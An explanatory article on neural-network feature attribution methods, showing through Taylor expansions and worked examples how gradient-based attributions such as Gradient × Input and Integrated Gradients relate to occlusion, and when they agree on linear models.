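# Gradient and perturbation attributions as first-order Taylor approximations

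## What do gradient and perturbation attributions measure?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by giving each input feature, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a review, a number that represents its share of the output. Perturbation methods get this number by removing or altering the feature, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. Gradient methods infer it without altering the input, by using calculus to compute how steeply the output rises or falls as the feature changes.

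Engineers use these attributions to check what a network relies on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) examined a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. It found that the network treated the word "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question, which the network's accuracy figures would not have shown.

A trained network is a function that takes $N$ numbers, the features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, and returns an output. A classifier returns one score per class, so we must first choose which score to explain, usually that of the correct class. Below, $S(x)$ is the chosen score and $R_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. $R_i$ is positive if the feature pushed the score up and negative if it held the score down. For images, researchers usually draw the attributions as a heatmap over the pixels.

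### Three formulas

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus wanted to know whether an image classifier really locates an object or merely uses its surroundings. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) they moved a grey square across the picture and monitored the classifier's output at each position. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, shrank the square to a single feature and replaced that feature with zero. They call this version Occlusion-1, and it is what "occlusion" means from here on:

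$$R_i^{\text{occ}} = S(x) - S(x_{i \leftarrow \bar{x}_i})$$

The second term is the score when feature $i$ is set to its baseline value $\bar{x}_i$, which represents the feature being absent, and every other feature is unchanged. If setting one pixel to its baseline lowers the score from 8.0 to 7.4, that pixel has an attribution of 0.6. Attributions depend a good deal on how much of the input is removed at a time. When Ancona and colleagues occluded the same photograph with patches of several sizes, the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only for the larger patches.

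The derivative of a function of one variable is its slope. For a function $S$ of $N$ features, the partial derivative $\partial S / \partial x_i$ is the slope when $x_i$ changes and the other features stay fixed. Gradient methods use the gradient, which is the list of all $N$ partial derivatives. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Baydin et al., 2015) uses the example $y = \ln(x_1) + x_1 x_2 - \sin(x_2)$ at the point $(2, 5)$. The partial derivative for $x_1$ is $1/x_1 + x_2 = 5.5$, and for $x_2$ it is $x_1 - \cos(x_2) \approx 1.72$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 therefore raises $y$ by about 0.055.

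Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

$$R_i^{\text{G×I}} = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the example, this gives $2 \times 5.5 = 11$ for $x_1$ and about 8.6 for $x_2$. These attributions sum to 19.6, although $y$ is only 11.65, because the formula does not require them to add up to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the method in 2016, originally to make heatmaps sharper.

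Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, takes slopes at many points instead of one. It starts from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, in which all features have their baseline values, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. Along the way it averages the partial derivative, and then it multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$R_i^{\text{IG}} = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

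The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions sum to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up all the small changes along the line gives the total change between its ends. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Completeness can be used to check the approximation, since more points are needed if the computed attributions add up to a value far from $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$.

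Layer-wise relevance propagation with the ε rule (ε-LRP) divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer, in proportion to their weighted contributions, until it reaches the input. DeepLIFT works backwards similarly, but it divides the difference between the outputs for the actual input and a baseline input.

### Why a baseline, and why zero

All of these methods compare the actual input with another input, even where the formula does not show it. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a comparison is needed because when people blame something for an outcome, they have in mind what would have happened without it. Most networks need a fixed number of inputs, so one cannot leave a feature out without retraining. The baseline stands in for the missing feature.

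Zero is the usual baseline. If a network has no additive constants and its activation functions all pass through the origin, an all-zero input produces an output of exactly zero. Ancona and colleagues observe that the output is often near zero in other networks too. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero, because the attributions then add up to roughly the whole score. They also recommend a baseline that carries no signal, and use a black picture for images and a zero embedding for text, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network. No actual word has the zero embedding, but training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector roughly represents a word with no importance. Gradient × Input also uses a zero baseline implicitly, since multiplying by $x_i$ is the same as multiplying by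 the distance from zero.

Ancona and colleagues describe zero as a reasonable but arbitrary choice of baseline. A baseline has to be a possible input, so the network cannot distinguish a missing pixel from one that has the baseline colour. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee show in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) that, with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale, because $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ is zero there. In their medical example, a model correctly predicts danger from a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal, but a zero baseline gives blood sugar an attribution of zero.

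The meaning of zero also depends on how the data were prepared. Ancona and colleagues rescaled their images of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke 1. Setting a pixel to zero in those images makes it an intermediate grey rather than background. Zero can be even harder to interpret inside a network. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which deals with microscope slides of tissue, rejects the zero vector because it may carry unintended meaning in the embedding space. For a tumour slide, it takes its baseline from slides without tumours.

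The choice of baseline can change the attributions, as a two-feature example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows. For $S(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, Integrated Gradients with the baseline $(0, 0)$ attributes 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ differs between the baseline and the input. Both results are correct, because the first explains the rise from $S(0,0)$ to $S(1,1)$ and the second explains the rise from $S(1,0)$ to $S(1,1)$.

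The choice of baseline also affects attributions for real classifiers. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares baselines on 500 photographs and a standard image network, ResNet18, using DiffID, a score for attribution quality on which higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a zero image as baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score. This is one network and one score, so the result does not show that blurring is the right baseline in general. But a comparison between a gradient attribution and an occlusion is informative only if both use the same baseline, because otherwise the choice of baseline could account for any difference between them.

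### Local and global questions

Ancona and colleagues distinguish two things that a user might want to know. A local attribution describes how the output responds to a tiny change around the actual input. A global attribution describes how much a feature contributed relative to its baseline. (Many authors, Sarpong and Commey among them, use "local" for any explanation of a single prediction. In that sense every method in this section is local, and the two uses should be kept apart.)

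Their example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05 \cdot x_1 + 10 \cdot x_2$$

The partial derivatives are 1.05 and 10. They measure the local effect of an extra dollar, which is nearly ten times larger for the second investment, regardless of the amounts invested. Now suppose that the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The predicted capital is 115,000 dollars, of which the first investment contributed 105,000 and the second 10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000, which does not fit its own total.) This reverses the ranking, since the first investment contributed most of the capital even though new money would earn more in the second.

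Someone who wants to alter an output needs the local answer, as with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a network err. Explaining an output generally requires the global answer, and occlusion and Integrated Gradients are both attempts to measure it. Ancona and colleagues class Gradient × Input as global because it multiplies by the feature's value, but the only slope it uses is the local one at the actual input. Using only the local slope does no harm in the investment example, because each dollar earns the same return whether it is the first or the last.

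The slope at an input can be a poor guide to how much a feature contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, a common building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a small change to $x$ would not affect the output, and Gradient × Input gives $x$ an attribution of zero. Occlusion gives it 1, because returning $x$ to its baseline of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients also gives 1, because the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2.

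### The price of each answer

Occlusion measures the effect directly, but gradients are still used because occlusion takes more computation. It needs one forward pass (an ordinary run of the network) for the original input and another for each feature. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one, so it takes 10,001 passes. Perturbation methods that average over plausible replacements for the missing pixels can take hours for a single image, according to Ancona and colleagues. Removing features in pairs to measure their joint effects would take nearly 50 million passes for the same 100 by 100 image.

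A gradient takes less computation than occlusion because it comes from the backward pass, the same procedure that computes the updates during training. Estimating each partial derivative by nudging a feature and rerunning the network would need just as many runs as occlusion. The estimates would also be inexact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains that small nudges magnify rounding errors and large ones miss the true slope.

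In the earlier example, $y = \ln(x_1) + x_1 x_2 - \sin(x_2)$, a forward pass at $(2, 5)$ computes and stores the logarithm (0.693), the product (10) and the sine (−0.959), and gives $y = 11.652$. The backward pass starts at $y$ with the value 1 and moves towards the inputs, multiplying by the slope of each operation it crosses. The variable $x_1$ affects $y$ through the logarithm, which contributes a slope of 0.5, and through the product, which contributes 5, for a total of 5.5. In the same pass, $x_2$ gets 2 from the product and −0.28 from the sine, for a total of 1.72. One backward pass would still be enough if the function had ten thousand inputs.

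According to Baydin and colleagues, the full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, and typically two or three times as much, however many inputs there are. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a slightly higher typical figure, about four to five times. The multiple is small either way, a result mathematicians call the cheap gradient principle. In a test with a formula from physics in 50 variables, Baydin and colleagues found that the backward method took 1.96 times as long as the formula itself, while estimating the slopes by nudging the inputs took 28.6 times as long. The backward pass does need extra memory, because it has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass.

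For the image of 10,000 pixels, Gradient × Input takes about as much compute as three runs of the network, using the upper end of the typical range, while occlusion takes 10,001 runs. Integrated Gradients with 20 to 300 points takes the equivalent of 60 to 900 runs, and the number of points does not have to grow with the number of pixels.

The ratio of more than three thousand to one favors computing the gradient, but whether the gradient equals the effect of removing each feature depends on the network. The two are equal for the investment model, while for the flattened function the gradient is 0 and the effect of removal is 1. The remaining questions are under which conditions gradient methods and occlusion give identical numbers, and how much the numbers differ when those conditions fail.

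## How does a gradient approximate the effect of removing a feature?

Occlusion changes a single feature, so its effect depends only on how the score varies with that feature. Let $\varphi(t)$ be the score when feature $i$ is set to $t$ and every other feature keeps its actual value. Then $\varphi(x_i)$ is the original score $S(x)$ and, with a zero baseline, $\varphi(0)$ is the score after occlusion. The slope $\varphi'(x_i)$ is the partial derivative $\partial S(x)/\partial x_i$, written $\partial_i S(x)$ from here on.

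### The estimate and its error

Anyone who knows the height and the slope of a curve at one point can guess its height elsewhere by following the tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at that point. Moving feature $i$ from $x_i$ to 0 is a step of $-x_i$, so the guess is $\varphi(0) \approx \varphi(x_i) - x_i \varphi'(x_i)$. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. Taylor's theorem also gives its error. If $\varphi$ has a continuous second derivative between 0 and $x_i$, then some point $\xi$ in that interval satisfies

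$$\varphi(0) = \varphi(x_i) - x_i\,\varphi'(x_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} x_i^2\,\varphi''(\xi)$$

The second derivative $\varphi''$ is the rate at which the slope itself changes, and so measures how sharply the curve bends. Subtracting both sides from $\varphi(x_i)$ and returning to the notation of the network gives

$$S(x) - S(x_{i \leftarrow 0}) = x_i\,\partial_i S(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} x_i^2\,\partial_{ii} S(\xi)$$

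The left side is the occlusion of feature $i$. On the right, $x_i\,\partial_i S(x)$ is Gradient × Input, and $\tfrac{1}{2} x_i^2\,\partial_{ii} S(\xi)$ is the amount by which it exceeds the occlusion. Gradient × Input therefore overestimates the occlusion when this second derivative is positive and underestimates it when negative. For a nonzero baseline $\bar{x}$, the factor $x_i$ becomes $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ in both terms.

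Taylor's theorem guarantees that $\xi$ exists but does not give its value, so the formula only bounds the error. If the second derivative has absolute value at most $L$ everywhere between 0 and $x_i$, the absolute error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} L x_i^2$. For a fixed $L$, doubling the distance to the baseline quadruples this bound.

Several systems use the approximation because it replaces many runs of a network with one gradient computation. *GAUGE* (2026) presents a classifier for records that combine several kinds of data, such as heart scans and tables of patient measurements, when some of the data are missing. The classifier weighs the evidence using first-order estimates of the effect of replacing each of its internal vectors with zeros. The paper derives the bound above for vectors, but the classifier never estimates the curvature in that bound, so the error is unknown when the classifier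 is used.

*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) uses the same approximation for video. One kind of occlusion fills the hidden region with many sampled contents and averages the resulting scores. To first order, this average depends only on the average content, so one calculation can replace scoring every sample. But the derivation assumes a small change to the input, and covering part of a video can change many pixels by a large amount. Attribution patching applies the approximation to components inside a language model.

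### How the error grows with the step

The function $S(x) = \tanh(x)$, a common activation function, shows how large the estimate's error can be. It rises steeply near zero and flattens towards 1 as $x$ grows. Its slope is $1 - \tanh^2(x)$, and its second derivative never exceeds 0.770 in absolute value. The last column uses this bound as $L$.

| Input | Occlusion | Gradient × Input | Error | Bound on the error |
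|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.5$ | 0.462 | 0.393 | 0.069 (15% too low) | 0.096 |
| $x = 2$ | 0.964 | 0.141 | 0.823 (85% too low) | 1.540 |

The error is twelve times as large at $x = 2$ as at $x = 0.5$, even though the second derivative is smaller in size there (0.136, compared with 0.727). This is because the step from 2 back to 0 is four times as long and passes through the bend in the curve. Correcting the estimate with the curvature at the input brings it to 0.484 at $x = 0.5$, which is 5% too high, but only to 0.414 at $x = 2$, which is still 57% too low.

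A classifier's last operation, the softmax, can add flattening of this kind when it turns the raw class scores (logits) into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one leads by 5 logits, and a single feature contributes the whole lead linearly. The correct class then has a probability of 0.993. Removing the feature lowers the logit by 5, and Gradient × Input also gives 5. If we explain the log probability instead, removing the feature lowers it by 0.686, but Gradient × Input gives 0.033. *GAUGE* uses the logit for this reason.

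At $x = 2$ the bound in the table is larger than the entire effect. Bounds of this type can be far looser in a real network. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) attributes a network's output to concepts, human-understandable properties such as the presence of wheels. It extracts the concepts from the internal activations of ResNet-50, an image network, and uses a decoder to rebuild the activations from them. The paper bounds the difference between the network's output and the sum of the baseline score and all the concept attributions. With a nonlinear decoder, the bound held in every test but exceeded the measured error by two to three orders of magnitude. A large bound therefore does not show that the gradient is wrong, although a small one would be reassuring.

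### Three average slopes

Occlusion can also be written exactly in terms of slopes, without any remainder. Ancona and colleagues give the formula

$$S(x) - S(x_{i \leftarrow 0}) = x_i \int_0^1 \partial_i S(x_{i \leftarrow \alpha x_i}) \, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ as that feature alone goes from zero to its actual value. Gradient × Input multiplies $x_i$ by the slope at the actual input, where this path ends. Integrated Gradients also multiplies $x_i$ by an average slope, but takes the average along the straight line on which all the features go from zero to their actual values together.

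For $S(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ at the input $(2, 3)$, where the score is 12, the three slopes lead to these attributions:

| Feature | Gradient × Input (slope at the input) | Occlusion (average along the feature's own axis) | Integrated Gradients (average along the diagonal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 2$ | $2 \times 12 = 24$ | $2 \times 6 = 12$ | $2 \times 4 = 8$ |
| $x_2 = 3$ | $3 \times 4 = 12$ | $3 \times 4 = 12$ | $3 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = 4$ |

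Gradient × Input gives twice the true effect of removing $x_1$ because the slope for $x_1$ increases with $x_1$. It matches occlusion for $x_2$ because the score is linear in $x_2$ when $x_1$ is fixed at 2. Integrated Gradients doesn't match occlusion for either feature, but only its attributions add up to 12.

By the same reasoning as completeness, integrating the gradient along any path that a perturbation follows gives the perturbation's exact effect, whatever the curvature. Integrated Gradients thus recovers the exact effect of removing all features at once. It differs from occlusion because it follows a different path, and using more points along the diagonal does not bring the two closer. With the baseline $(0, 3)$, only $x_1$ changes, so Integrated Gradients would reproduce the occlusion of $x_1$. Doing this for every feature would take a separate integral each time, which is more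 computation than occlusion itself.

An average over many slopes does not necessarily estimate occlusion better than a single slope. Ancona and colleagues found that Gradient × Input approximated occlusion better than the other gradient methods did in a network of tanh units that classifies handwritten digits. This suggests that for each pixel, the slope at the input was close to the average slope along that pixel's own axis.

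### Removing several features together

The error formula for removing feature $i$ contains only $\partial_{ii} S$, the curvature in that feature's own direction. Every other feature $j$ stays fixed, so the formula has no cross-derivatives $\partial_{ij} S$, which measure how the slope for feature $i$ changes when feature $j$ moves. This holds even for a pure interaction such as $S = x_1 x_2$. At $(2, 3)$, removing either feature lowers the score by 6, and Gradient × Input also gives 6 for each.

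If both features go to zero, the score again falls by 6, but the two attributions add up to 12. For a group $G$ of features that go to zero together, Taylor's theorem gives

$$S(x) - S(x_{G \leftarrow 0}) = \sum_{i \in G} x_i\,\partial_i S(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in G} \sum_{j \in G} x_i x_j\,\partial_{ij} S(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ now lies on the straight line between the original input and the input without the group. The double sum includes the curvature of each feature and the cross-derivatives of every pair within the group. In the example, both curvatures are zero and the cross-derivative is 1. It enters once for each order of the pair, so the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(6 + 6) = 6$. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, prove the corresponding result for image patches: occluding a patch brings in the interactions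 among its pixels, which are absent when a single pixel is occluded.

An earlier experiment indicates how much of the effect of removing a feature a second-order expansion misses. In *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) compared occlusion attributions for handwritten digits with second-order Taylor expansions at the input. They expressed the squared difference as a percentage of the squared size of the occlusion attributions.

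| Area removed | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.05% | 13.17% |
| 2 × 2 pixels | 0.35% | 21.22% |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 2.00% | 35.93% |

The discrepancy grew with patch size in both networks. Because the measure squares the differences, 13.17% means a typical discrepancy of about 36% of the attributions' size. Both networks had three layers and smooth sigmoid activations, so even a small convolutional network's output can vary in ways that its slope and curvature at one point do not capture.

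Zeroing one colour pixel or word removes a group of features, because a colour pixel usually has three channels and a word's embedding has many components. *GAUGE* therefore uses the full Hessian for each vector in its bound, including cross-derivatives between the vector's components. The classifier scores a vector by adding the absolute contributions of its components, so contributions of +3 and −3 give 6 instead of cancelling to 0 as they would in the Taylor estimate. This keeps such a vector from looking irrelevant, but the total no longer estimates how much removing the vector would change the output.

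### Networks built from ReLUs

If ReLU is a network's only nonlinearity, the score is piecewise linear. As one feature varies, the score follows straight segments that meet at kinks, where some ReLU switches on or off. Gradient × Input can differ from occlusion when there is a kink between the feature's original value and zero. In the earlier example of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, Gradient × Input is 0 and occlusion is 1. Setting the second derivative to zero in the error formula would miss this difference, because the second derivative is zero along each segment but does not exist at the kinks.

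The formula fails here because Taylor's theorem requires a second derivative along the whole step. *GAUGE* therefore restricts its bound to steps that stay within one activation region, a set of inputs for which the same ReLUs are on. Smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU do not need this restriction.

The exact error for a piecewise linear function comes from following the slope from the input back to zero. Gradient × Input uses the starting slope for the entire distance. Suppose that there is a kink at $t_k$, and let $\delta_k$ be the slope just above it minus the slope just below it. The starting slope is then wrong by $\delta_k$ for the remaining distance to the baseline, which is $|t_k|$. Adding up all the kinks between the input and zero gives

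$$S(x) - S(x_{i \leftarrow 0}) = x_i\,\partial_i S(x) - \sum_k \delta_k\,|t_k|$$

The example above has one kink, at 1, where the slope drops from 1 to 0. So $\delta_k = -1$, the remaining distance is 1, and the formula gives $0 + 1 = 1$, the correct value.

The error from a kink depends on its position. For $S(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3)$ at $x = 4$, the slope is 2 and Gradient × Input is 8, but removing $x$ lowers the score by only 4. The slope changes by 1 at each kink, but the kink at 3 adds an error of 3 and the kink at 1 adds an error of 1. The kink closer to the input causes a larger error because the slope at the input is wrong for more of the step from 4 to 0. Errors from kinks with opposite changes in slope can also offset each other, so the number of kinks alone does not determine the total error.

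Deng and colleagues handle the missing derivatives by modelling ReLU networks with softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. This makes the Taylor expansion valid, but the error bound gets looser as softplus gets closer to ReLU. Softplus with sharpness $\beta$, defined as $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, has a second derivative of up to $\beta/4$. If softplus with $\beta = 100$ replaces the ReLU in $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the bound at $x = 2$ is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 25 \times 2^2 = 50$, while the actual error remains about 1. The sum over kinks avoids this problem but requires finding the kinks.

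### The slope at the input and the slope at the baseline

Deng and colleagues (2020) call Gradient × Input a first-order Taylor attribution with respect to the baseline point zero. The gradient is evaluated at the actual input $x$, not at the baseline, because their framework expands the function at $x$ unless they specify otherwise. The step starts at $x$ and ends at the baseline.

Multiplying the input by the slope at the baseline, instead of the slope at the input, gives another attribution. The slope of $\tanh$ at zero is 1, so for $x = 2$ the estimate is 2, more than twice the true effect of 0.964, whereas Gradient × Input gives 0.141. For $x = 0.5$ the estimate is 0.5, which is closer to the true 0.462 than the 0.393 from Gradient × Input. With several features, this method estimates what Kůr and colleagues call insertion, the change in score when one feature takes its actual value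 and all the others stay at zero. Insertion and occlusion can differ widely. For $S = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, inserting either feature alone doesn't change the score, but removing either one lowers it by 6.

In their 2020 paper, Deng and colleagues define the step $\Delta_i$ as the baseline minus the input, which equals $-x_i$ for a zero baseline. They then write Gradient × Input as the slope times $\Delta_i$, so the result has the wrong sign. Substituting $\Delta_i = x_i$ corrects the first-order term but reverses the sign of the curvature term in their second-order formula for occlusion. For $\tanh$ at 0.5, this reversal makes the formula give 0.302 instead of 0.484.

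The later paper by Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expands at the baseline instead. It nevertheless identifies Gradient × Input, with its slope at the input, with a term of that expansion, whose slope belongs to the baseline. The two are different quantities in general, as the paper's own example of a network that recognises study rooms shows:

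$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. When all three objects are present, the slope for the book is $3 + 2 = 5$, so Gradient × Input is 5. In the empty room the slope is 3, so the expansion at the baseline assigns 3 to the book. Removing the book lowers the score from 5 to 0, so in this case the slope at the input gives the exact effect.

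The change of expansion point also explains why the papers appear to contradict each other about occlusion. Deng et al. (2020) wrote that occluding a single feature leaves out interactions, while Deng et al. (2023) proved that it includes every interaction involving that feature. In an expansion at the input, the book's slope of 5 already contains the contribution of the desk and the lamp, so no separate interaction term appears. In an expansion at the empty room, the same contribution appears as an interaction worth 2, and removing the book removes all of it. The occlusion is 5 in both cases. If the score had no interactions and no curvature, the slope would be the same in the full room and the empty one, and the expansion point would not matter.

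## Why do all the methods agree on a linear model?

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant:

$$S(x) = \sum_i a_i x_i + b$$

A linear model has the same slope $a_i$ for feature $i$ at every input, so it has no curvature or interactions. Ancona and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that occlusion, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT all give feature $i$ the attribution $a_i x_i$ on such a model when the baseline is zero. They also claim that only a linear model lets all five methods pass a strict test of additivity, but the published proof of that claim has a gap.

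### Five calculations

Gradient × Input multiplies $x_i$ by the slope $a_i$. Deng and colleagues describe it as a method that treats any network as linear, and this model is linear. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between the baseline and the input, and because the slope is $a_i$ everywhere, the average is also $a_i$. Occlusion subtracts two scores that differ only in the term $a_i x_i$, so $b$ and the other terms cancel, leaving $a_i x_i$.

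ε-LRP starts from the whole score $S(x)$ and passes feature $i$ the fraction $a_i x_i / (\sum_j a_j x_j + b)$ of it. The denominator equals $S(x)$, so the feature receives $a_i x_i$, and the constant keeps $b$. DeepLIFT starts from the difference $S(x) - S(0) = \sum_j a_j x_j$ and divides it in proportion to the same terms, which again gives $a_i x_i$.

For $S = 3x_1 - x_2$ at $(3, 2)$, the score is 7 and the calculations are as follows.

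| Method | $x_1 = 3$ | $x_2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | $3 \times 3 = 9$ | $2 \times (-1) = -2$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $3 \times$ average slope of 3 $= 9$ | $2 \times$ average slope of −1 $= -2$ |
| Occlusion | $7 - (-2) = 9$ | $7 - 9 = -2$ |
| ε-LRP | $\tfrac{9}{7}$ of 7 $= 9$ | $-\tfrac{2}{7}$ of 7 $= -2$ |
| DeepLIFT | $\tfrac{9}{7}$ of $(7 - 0) = 9$ | $-\tfrac{2}{7}$ of $(7 - 0) = -2$ |

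The result also holds for a network of several linear layers. Ancona and colleagues show that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT differ from an ordinary backward pass only at the activation functions, where they replace the slope with a ratio. ε-LRP uses the function's output divided by its input, and DeepLIFT uses the change in output divided by the change in input. In a linear network, the activation functions return their input unchanged, so the slope and both ratios are 1.

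Whether ε-LRP agrees with the other methods depends on the constant $b$ and on ε, a small number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Sarpong and Commey list a version of the rule that leaves constants out of the denominator, so that the features share the entire score. If we add 7 to the example, the score becomes 14 and this version gives 18 and −4, while the other four methods still give 9 and −2. Ancona and colleagues assume that ε is negligible, but it matters when the score is close to zero. At $(1, 3)$ the example has a score of exactly 0, so ε-LRP gives both features 0, although their contributions are 3 and −3.

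### Other baselines, and the slope by itself

With a baseline $\bar{x}$ other than zero, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all return $a_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, call this the natural way to divide a change in a linear function among its variables. Gradient × Input and ε-LRP have no baseline, so they still return $a_i x_i$. If the baseline in the example is $(1, 1)$, the first three methods give 6 and −1, which add up to the rise in score from 2 to 7. The other two still give 9 and −2. Measuring every feature from its baseline value before applying the methods makes all five agree again.

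Gradient × Input depends on a feature's zero point, which for some features, such as temperature, is a convention. Suppose a model's score rises by 2 for each degree Celsius and is 0 at 0 °C. At 20 °C, Gradient × Input is 40. If we rewrite the model to accept degrees Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68 °F, the slope is 1.11 and Gradient × Input is 75.6. If we instead multiply the slope by the difference from a baseline of 10 °C (50 °F), the attribution is 20 in both units. One of Sun and Sundararajan's requirements for an attribution method is that its results do not depend on a feature's units or zero point.

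Even when the model is linear, the raw gradient differs from the other methods' attributions because it isn't multiplied by the size of the feature. In the example, the gradient is $(3, -1)$, while the other methods give $(9, -2)$. In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, local and global attributions rank the investments in opposite orders, although they write that the two converge on a linear model.

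*Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) extends the equivalence to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. A linear model has the same slope $a_i$ at every copy, so the average is also $a_i$, and multiplying it by the input, as the paper does, gives $a_i x_i$. (The paper's "Saliency Map" is also Gradient × Input, although the name usually means the raw gradient.) The equivalence requires the average to keep the signs of the slopes. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values, which would turn the −2 for $x_2$ into 2.

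Because the methods agree on a linear model, researchers can use one to find mistakes in the software that computes the attributions, but not to determine which method explains a network best. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the methods only on nonlinear models.

### Sensitivity-n

Attributions are easiest to use if they can be added, so that the total for a group of features equals the effect of removing the group. Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it for a given $n$ if every set $G$ of $n$ features obeys

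$$\sum_{i \in G} R_i = S(x) - S(x_{G \leftarrow 0})$$

For $n = 1$, this is the definition of occlusion. When $n$ is the total number of features $N$, it is completeness. Values in between cover groups of every other size, such as pairs of pixels.

On a linear model, setting a group of features to zero removes their terms $a_i x_i$ from the sum and leaves the other terms unchanged. The score therefore falls by exactly the sum of their attributions, whatever the size of the group. In the example, removing both features lowers the score from 7 to 0, a drop equal to the sum of their attributions, $9 - 2 = 7$.

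A nonlinear model generally cannot meet so many conditions. Twenty features form 1,048,575 groups, and an attribution method has only 20 numbers to match the effects of removing each group. Ancona and colleagues therefore also measure how closely the two sides of the equation correlate in real networks.

Proposition 4 also covers models that are linear only on the inputs of a particular task, as long as those inputs include the ones the methods create: the baseline, the inputs with features removed, and the points on the line that Integrated Gradients follows. The earlier example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is linear for all $x$ above 1, but Gradient × Input and occlusion disagree there because occlusion sets $x$ to zero, which is outside that region.

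### Does additivity imply linearity?

For the other direction, Ancona and colleagues argue that a nonlinear model must contain two features $i$ and $j$ whose joint removal has a different effect from the two single removals added together:

$$S(x) - S(x_{i,j \leftarrow 0}) \neq \big[S(x) - S(x_{i \leftarrow 0})\big] + \big[S(x) - S(x_{j \leftarrow 0})\big]$$

No method could then satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2, because each method gives a feature only one number. But the inequality fails for nonlinear models whose score is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature.

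The model $S = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has a score of 5 at $(1, 2)$. The slopes there are 2 and 4, so Gradient × Input gives 2 and 8. Between zero and the input, the slopes average 1 and 2, so Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 4.

| Features removed | Fall in score | Sum of occlusions | Sum of Integrated Gradients | Sum of Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $5 - 4 = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | $5 - 1 = 4$ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
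| both | $5 - 0 = 5$ | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Occlusion and Integrated Gradients satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ here, although the model is not linear. ε-LRP and DeepLIFT also give 1 and 4 if the network computes each square in a separate unit, which leaves Gradient × Input as the only method that fails Sensitivity-n.

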